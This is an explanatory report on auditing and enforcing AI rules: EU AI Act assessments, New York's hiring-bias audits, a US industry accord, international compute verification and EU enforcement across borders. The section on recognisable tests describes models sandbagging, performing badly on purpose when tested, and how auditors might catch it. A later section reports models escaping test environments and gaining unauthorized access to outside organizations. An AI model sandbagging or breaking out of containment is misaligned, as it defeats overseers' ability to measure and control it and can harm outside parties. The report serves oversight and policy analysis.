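*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 11 broad requirements, 48 narrower ones and 66 checks. For example, Article 15 requires robustness, which includes resistance to attack. The matching check is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses.

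Researchers working with the Swedish manufacturer Scania tried the list of checks on an AI system that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles. For the red-teaming check, testers ran artificial attacks on the system, including manipulated clock-synchronization messages. One check for human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, is whether engineers can override the system's decisions.

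Buscemi and colleagues classify only 13 of the 66 checks as tests. The other 53 concern procedures, documents and safeguards, so an auditor could complete much of the list through paperwork and interviews. The list also has no pass marks. For red-teaming, the auditor examines whether anyone attacked the system, but the list doesn't specify how many attacks it must withstand. In the Scania case, many entries are still instructions about what to document or build rather than results.

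In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that an assessor should examine both how a company built a system and how the system performs, because either alone gives an incomplete picture. Under their method, the assessor interviews people ranging from managers to those the system affects, and reviews data, models and test results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but they ran both trials themselves.

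### Which EU systems need an outside assessor

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Most providers can do the assessment themselves, but some systems need a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to do it.

Providers of AI for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, generally assess their own compliance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies biometric systems as the only listed systems that need an outside assessment. Even their providers may assess themselves under Article 43 if they have fully applied the relevant harmonized European standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, counts as high-risk only if existing law already requires an outside assessment of the product, so high-risk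 AI in these products does need one. As of early 2026, no member state had formally designated a notified body to carry out outside assessments under the Act.

The Singaporean firm that fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 to score job applicants could therefore declare its own product compliant, if it is the system's provider. Ghanem and Al-Bander give this kind of self-assessment a 1 on the scale for control of the auditor, and assessment by a notified body a 3. They note that Article 43 does not cover shared technology or the strength of the evidence.

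The EU does not require conformity assessments for general-purpose models, but its voluntary code of practice commits signatories to independent outside evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues list Meta and Chinese AI companies among the developers that had not signed the code by January 2026.

### New York's mandatory bias audits

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), Local Law 144 requires employers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

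The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The city's rules specify what the auditor must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors largely decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may also leave out some historical data if they disclose that they did so.

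For *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large check of compliance, 155 student investigators looked for the required disclosures from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted a report. An outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. The researchers, from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, conclude in Consumer Reports' *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the disclosures.

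In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

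RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) lists fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but these deter few employers if the city rarely finds violations. The department has since promised more active enforcement. Both reviews measured disclosure and enforcement, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the audits. They do show that companies can easily avoid a duty to hire an auditor when each company decides whether the duty applies and no inspector can readily check.

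### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have voluntarily promised the US government that they will undergo outside audits. Their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

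Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. An auditor who started work on 31 December could therefore wait a month for the standards to audit against.

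The controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from accessing other systems in unintended ways. The listed subjects do not include training data, licences or the naming of base models. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions a duty to publish the findings or give them to the government. The auditors have no deadline.

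The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so it sets no legal penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In an opinion article in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains of a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. The question is still a good one, because an auditor the company chooses and pays would get only a 2 for control on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose.

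Under the accord, SpaceX, the new owner of Cursor's parent company, could include Composer 2 in its audit if it counts the model as a frontier model, but Moonshot and Fireworks AI have not promised such an audit.

### Who pays, and who can do the work

An auditor who hopes for another contract, or for access to the next model, has a reason to soften bad news. In other fields, auditors treat a client as a possible threat to their independence if it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees, such as the accord's signatories, would get almost 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits.

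Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' fees never depend on the findings, that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a client. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors of listed US companies.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has an interest in being hired again. An insurer, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy could pay instead. An insurer would want an accurate audit because it pays for accidents, though it might care less about harm for which nobody can claim compensation. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

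Auditors are also scarce. In January 2026 the specialized non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI probably employed only a few hundred people full-time for this work. Accounting firms and security testers could supply more staff, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole result. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

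AI tools could do some of the work, but an auditor who used a model from the same family as the audited company's would risk missing the same problems. New York's experience suggests that requiring audits by law may not quickly create a broad market of auditors. Three firms produced over half of the published bias audits there, according to AI Audits USA.

### Outdated results and recognizable tests

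If Cursor updated Composer three times a day, a three-week audit at level 1 would span 63 versions, and the report would describe a model that customers no longer used.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when the audited system changes in an important way. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and method of deployment it covers. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, once or twice a year, and examine new releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would monitor the model's behaviour daily. This should work for occasional large releases, but nobody has agreed on how big a change must be to end a certificate. Counting every Composer update would end one within hours, while counting only large updates could let many small ones add up unnoticed. Extensive continuous monitoring also belongs to level 3, which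 was not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

A model may also behave differently in a test, for example by deliberately performing badly to stay below a safety threshold. A company could also make the results misleading by training the model on the test questions. To prevent that, auditors can run tests where the company can't see them, and companies can promise not to keep or train on the questions. Auditors can also plant distinctive text in a test and later check whether the model has learned it.

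These measures protect the questions, but a model could still recognize an unfamiliar test because the task looks artificial. More realistic tasks would help, as would access to the model's written reasoning, which level 1 includes, and to samples of logs from ordinary use, which begins at level 2. By comparing the logs with the test results, auditors could detect a model that behaves well in tests and badly in ordinary use, unless the bad behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample.

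### Does an audit of the base model cover a modified one?

Some findings about a base model remain true after another company modifies it. If an auditor established where Moonshot got the training data for Kimi K2.5, that finding would still hold after Cursor trained the model further to make Composer 2, and Composer 2 would inherit any problem the auditor had found.

Findings about behaviour are much less durable. Because a little fine-tuning can remove safeguards, a report that a base model refuses dangerous requests is weak evidence that a modified version will. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known model and misses a riskier version, such as one fine-tuned for a particular customer. Even if the weights are identical, a different system prompt, a weaker filter or access to a new tool can make the audit misleading.

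An auditor can design tests with later modifications in mind. Testing a model without its safeguards gives an idea of what users could do if a modifier removed those safeguards. OpenAI went further before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It studied whether fine-tuning could increase the model's dangerous abilities, and outside reviewers criticized drafts of that work. If a well-equipped developer tries hard to make a model dangerous and fails, a small firm with less data and computing power will probably fail too. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a modifier that trains the model much more than the testers did, as Cursor probably would have.

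Composer 2 would therefore need its own audit, although a good report on Kimi K2.5 could shorten it. If that report gave the hash of the weights, the settings and the test procedure, the second auditor could run the same tests on both models and concentrate on the differences. The first auditor may refuse to share secret tests, but running them inside trusted hardware, as in Attestable Audits, could allow their reuse without revealing the questions. A foreign regulator might still not accept the first auditor's report. There may also have been no such report on Kimi K2.5, since in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

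## Could rival governments check each other's AI development?

A company can invite an auditor in, but inspectors from a rival state would also need permission from the company's government. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither country's companies would release a model trained with more than 10^25 operations until it had passed certain safety tests. Each government would want evidence that the other was complying, and would have to assume that the other might order its chipmakers, cloud companies and developers to help hide a violation.

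In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues draw on 18 expert interviews to examine whether rival governments could check each other's AI development. They cover only large-scale computing, defined as using thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. They propose tracking chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms are too compact for inspectors to find.

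### Four claims to check

The party under inspection, or prover, would first declare its large clusters of chips and what it ran on them. The verifier would then have to confirm four claims:

- The prover did the training and other work it declared.
- That work followed the agreed rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no hidden clusters.

If all four are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. But a cheater needs to defeat only one of the four checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration and a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one. Inspectors would then catch about 30% of violations.

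### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data produced a model | The owner or the chipmaker may be able to defeat them | Chips have basic versions, but probably none that would withstand a state |
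| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware | Research stage |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the chips did more work than the prover declared | Imprecise | Simple sensors exist, but the methods of analysis are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | A small, loyal group can keep a secret | Could start soon |
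| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | In use already |

Security features in chips would reveal the most, because the chip itself would record each job. Hardware attestation already lets a willing host prove what it has loaded, but under a treaty the host must also be unable to leave jobs out of the record. The chip would have to start only with approved system software that logged everything. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost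 about $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, since both sides could agree on a simple design and take apart randomly chosen units to look for hidden functions. One such device, a network tap, would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange. But the fastest links are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so tapping every link would require new hardware. Taps further from the chips would capture less, and encrypted traffic would reveal little unless the prover shared the key.

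Power meters are easier to add, but they can't identify the model that a cluster trained, so inspectors would also have to rerun samples of the declared training. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and operate the machines, and the prover (the side being checked) would guard the building and control what information left it.

The other three layers rely on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. In the proposed whistleblower programme, employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier had secured. All visits would last the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and as AI does more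 of the research, fewer people will need to know about it. Interviews have the same weakness. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies could check a rival's AI development without its cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries without strong intelligence agencies might have to trust the United States and China to watch each other.

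If each of the six layers independently caught half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape. But the layers aren't fully independent, since a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The layers can also strengthen one another. Tampering with a chip's design, for example, would involve many people at the manufacturer, any of whom might report it.

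Baker and colleagues conclude that the verification layers based on people could provide some assurance fairly quickly, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. In early 2025, most of those problems were receiving little or no work. The treaty-grade audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would need many of the same tools.

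### A compute account

To check whether a known data centre has done undeclared work, the verifier can compare the work its chips could have done with the work the prover declared. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second. Its utilization, the share of that maximum that goes into useful work, is 40%. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips can perform:

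10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The company declares a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, and the inspectors confirm it. Another 1.1 × 10^25 operations remain unexplained, enough to train a second model above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 40%.

| Utilization | Total operations | Left after the declared run |
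|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 × 10^25 | Almost none |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

Each percentage point of utilization adds about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, and the unexplained remainder falls below the EU threshold if utilization was under about 38.6%. An error of less than two points could therefore determine whether the unexplained computation looks large enough for a secret model. If utilization was 26%, the company's inefficiency would account for the whole gap.

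Companies commonly reach about 50% of their chips' peak speed in training, according to Baker and colleagues, but the figure varies with the model, the chips and the software. If inspectors assume 40% and the company achieves 50%, it can declare 3.1 × 10^25 operations and hide another 7.8 × 10^24. With 100,000 chips, it could hide 7.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight times the EU threshold. If inspectors assume 50% and an honest company achieves only 40%, they will wrongly suspect it of hiding work.

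Baker and colleagues would rather assume high utilization and then reduce the false alarms. Inspectors could estimate the best utilization a company could realistically achieve on the declared work, and help less efficient companies reach it. This would give a rival technical help, but Baker and colleagues argue that the rival's gain would be limited because many companies already reach half the theoretical maximum.

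Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. If each chip drew one kilowatt, the 10,000 chips would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. That figure is difficult to convert into operations because the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the age of the chips. Some training programs repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job produces on a trusted cluster.

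None of these estimates would prove a violation by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Partial penalties would be another option.

### Identifying customers who rent large clusters

Governments don't need a treaty to make cloud companies identify their largest customers. Renting the 10,000 chips in the example for 90 days would cost about $43 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and no cloud company would overlook a customer spending that much.

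In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department didn't finish the rule before President Biden left office, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

A customer could get around such a rule by renting 2,000 chips from each of five companies. The companies would have to share customers' identities with one another or with a regulator to notice the total. The customer could also use a shell company or an intermediary. For example, a cloud company that rented machines to Fireworks AI might not know that the machines were helping to train a model for Cursor.

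By identifying its customers, a cloud company would learn who was paying and for how many hours, but not what they were training. This could still help investigators assign blame after a violation. A cloud company that had reported the customer was probably not involved. If it had not reported a run it must have noticed, investigators would have reason to suspect it too.

### Checking where exported chips are

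The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so it wants to know whether chips sold elsewhere stay there. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on chips' locations. The draft allows for facility inspections, company statements, or "pings", in which a chip signals its location (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

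One way to make a ping hard to fake is to measure how long the reply takes. A server in Singapore sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

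Inferring a chip's location from its replies assumes that the secret key hasn't left the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could keep it on a computer in Singapore, which would reply to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the owner may have smuggled the chip or just switched it off. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company could rent it over the internet.

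In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Both sides have a stake in the answer, so a public trial would be better evidence than either statement.

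Lawmakers want to pass the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures as part of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported on this plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

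Congress had not passed the defence bill by 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that a senator had called on it to do so without delay. Two days later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that criticism of NVIDIA's chief executive at a Senate hearing had led lawmakers to back the package.

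Such a law would help the United States monitor American chips, but it would give China no way to check what American companies do. It also wouldn't cover chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei. A treaty would need a broader system that tracked chips of every make from the factory until their destruction.

### Why rivals might agree, and what could go wrong

Rival governments have a strong reason to want verification, because a country that slows down for safety may fall behind one that only pretends to. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Verification might also allow less drastic export controls, since the United States could sell more chips abroad if it could check what buyers did with them.

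A verifier that examined a model could try to steal it. Baker and colleagues propose running the tests on secured machines that release very little information, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". This should protect the weights well, because a machine that could release one kilobyte a day would need almost three million years to leak a one-terabyte model. A clever training method would be harder to protect because it might fit into a few kilobytes, so the prover would also have to check what each message contained.

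Verification could also concentrate power. Some designs include chips that block computing work that breaks the rules, and whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Alternatively, the country being checked could issue its own licences while the country checking it watched but had no veto. Baker and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing, which would keep inspectors away from most businesses and private computers. These limits are sensible, but governments would have to resist loosening them later.

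However, the exemption for small-scale computing would let people strip the safeguards from a model undetected, because this takes too little compute for inspectors who count chips to notice. Baker and colleagues accept this limit, though they think on-chip features or network taps might keep a secret model encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5, which anyone can copy.

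A government could also spread a large training run over many small sites. Cursor trained Composer 2 on clusters in several regions, so this is at least partly practical. Baker and colleagues reply that tracking each chip from the factory onward and encouraging whistleblowers would still work against scattered clusters. If thousands of consumer devices could handle the training, the technical layers of verification would fail, and the verifier would have to hope that one of the many people involved would report it.

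Progress in AI makes verification harder over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in two years. In the example with 10,000 chips, an error of five percentage points in utilization amounts to 3.9 × 10^24 operations, so inspectors could miss the whole training run. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't keep a given ability out of reach forever. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand the risks and prepare defences. If that took too long, governments could also limit chip manufacturing, which the researchers describe as a costly option.

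### The Paris Call and the UN's call for a framework

Governments have started to ask for verification but haven't agreed on how to do it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Dutch government published its text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which describes as urgent "tangible and immediate results" in verification and other areas. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and say they will publish the non-sensitive results. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to build ways to shut down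 their models, including during training.

The declaration contains no compute accounts, inspections or checks on chips. Its closest match to the six layers is a promise by governments to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. But it doesn't say that a foreign verifier could use those channels, as a treaty would require. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks enforcement power.

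The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories to the Call, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. Two weeks later, President Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain market access.

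On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He called for it to be developed within a year and backed by independent oversight. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and help for countries that can't carry out these measures themselves. The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries needed "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

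A year might be enough to agree on common tests or to set up a pilot whistleblower programme. It is probably too short for the technical layers, which Baker and colleagues would develop, then test against attack, then install. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the negotiation would fall to his successor.

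## Why is it hard to enforce the rules across borders?

No treaty yet lets governments inspect each other's AI development, so a regulator has to apply its own country's law to companies that may be on another continent. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

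### The AI Office's powers

The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as steps meant to escalate.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it |
| 93 | Require a provider to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
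| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For Cursor, the maximum fine would be about $60 million at its revenue in early 2026. Article 101 applies the same 3% limit to a provider that refuses to give information or access. Christoph gives a lower maximum for such refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and notified bodies. If the fine for refusing were lower, a company with a serious violation to hide would find it cheaper to refuse.

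The power to evaluate models is broad on paper. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal which tests the evaluators ran. In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement.

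But all of this goes through the provider. An evaluator who wanted to see the machines that run Composer 2 would have to ask Cursor to arrange it with Fireworks AI.

### The first requests

The AI Office calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

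The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The news came out two days later, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

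There seem to have been two sets of questions, one sent to more than 30 companies about copyright, including the public summary of training data, and another sent to selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the subjects of the second set: how the developer stops people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators get, what the developer does with their recommendations, and how it monitors use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later added the question of whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

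The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot was one of them or whether any Asian developer replied. A missing training-data summary is easy to spot because the law requires developers to publish it, but the AI Office has to start from the companies' own written accounts when it checks security.

The European Commission's AI Office has few people to check companies' answers to its requests. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen gave parliament a slightly higher figure of over 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Either way, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request. A report by the think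 tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Tips from insiders could make up for some of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A German firm whose supplier never sent the required documentation could report the supplier there. The firm would know about the missing documents long before the AI Office did, although it might hesitate to accuse a company it depends on.

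### Models that were never on sale

The first serious cases involve models that escaped from tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its AI had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a press report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

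On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation.

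Any such case would have to overcome Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the model with the broadest confirmed role was an "internal-only research model". If that model was never on the market, the exemption appears to cover it.

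The Commission takes a wider view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its statement that duties to reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pretraining run. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions developed from the same run as one model. If the research model shared a pretraining run with a model that OpenAI already sold, the Commission could argue that OpenAI was testing a product already on the market. OpenAI's training records should show whether the two models shared a run.

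*Internal Deployment in the AI Act (2025)* argues that the Act also covers a general-purpose model that isn't sold, once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. A model that a company's engineers use every day to write code is hard to call an experiment. But Recital 97 of the Act excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

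Lawyers have not settled whether the Act can be used against unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the question is complex because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers but needs more staff and political support to use them. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May, which suggests that the Commission already counts accidents in testing as reportable.

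Lawmakers could remove the doubt by naming internal use in the law. California's SB 53 does this for the largest developers, which must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU's code of practice offers a partial remedy by committing its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to reassess risks after a serious incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether the two companies have kept those commitments.

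The exemption also matters for supply chains because a developer can use an unreleased model to write training data for the one it sells. If the law doesn't cover the unreleased model, an investigator who traces a flaw back to it may have no right to look further.

### A company with nothing to seize

Clearview AI, a US company, collected billions of photos of faces from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said that Clearview had ignored the authorities' decisions, and filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers.

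Clearview had no office in the EU and said it had no customers there, so the authorities had no bank account to freeze and no licence to revoke. They could not count on American courts either, because those courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines and penalties. That rule applies to foreign public law in general, so it would cover fines under the AI Act as well as fines for privacy violations.

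The AI Act tries to secure a local contact in advance. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative.

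Requiring providers to have a representative makes it easier to obtain documents but not to collect fines. Article 101 allows fines on providers and does not mention their representatives, so a representative might be a small office that holds little besides documents. EU privacy law already had a similar requirement, and Clearview had no representative when Italy fined it. The requirement also doesn't apply to free and open-source models without systemic risk, which probably include Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot may not need a representative for it.

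Two other remedies are more likely to work against a company like Clearview. A regulator can pursue the managers personally, as the Dutch authority said it would consider, which could at least complicate their travel. It can also act against local customers, as Sweden's privacy authority did in 2021 when it fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview unlawfully. A regulator can easily find a local police force and collect a fine from it, and a supplier whose customers expect fines will lose sales. For AI models, the equivalent of the local customer is the deployer, though it may be the party that knows least about how the model was made.

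The Commission also has only five years to impose a fine and, once the decision is final, another five to collect it. Each attempt to collect restarts the second period, so a debtor can't just wait for it to run out. But a company that never plans to do business in Europe can ignore the fine without waiting for the period to end.

### Blocking a service that people can download

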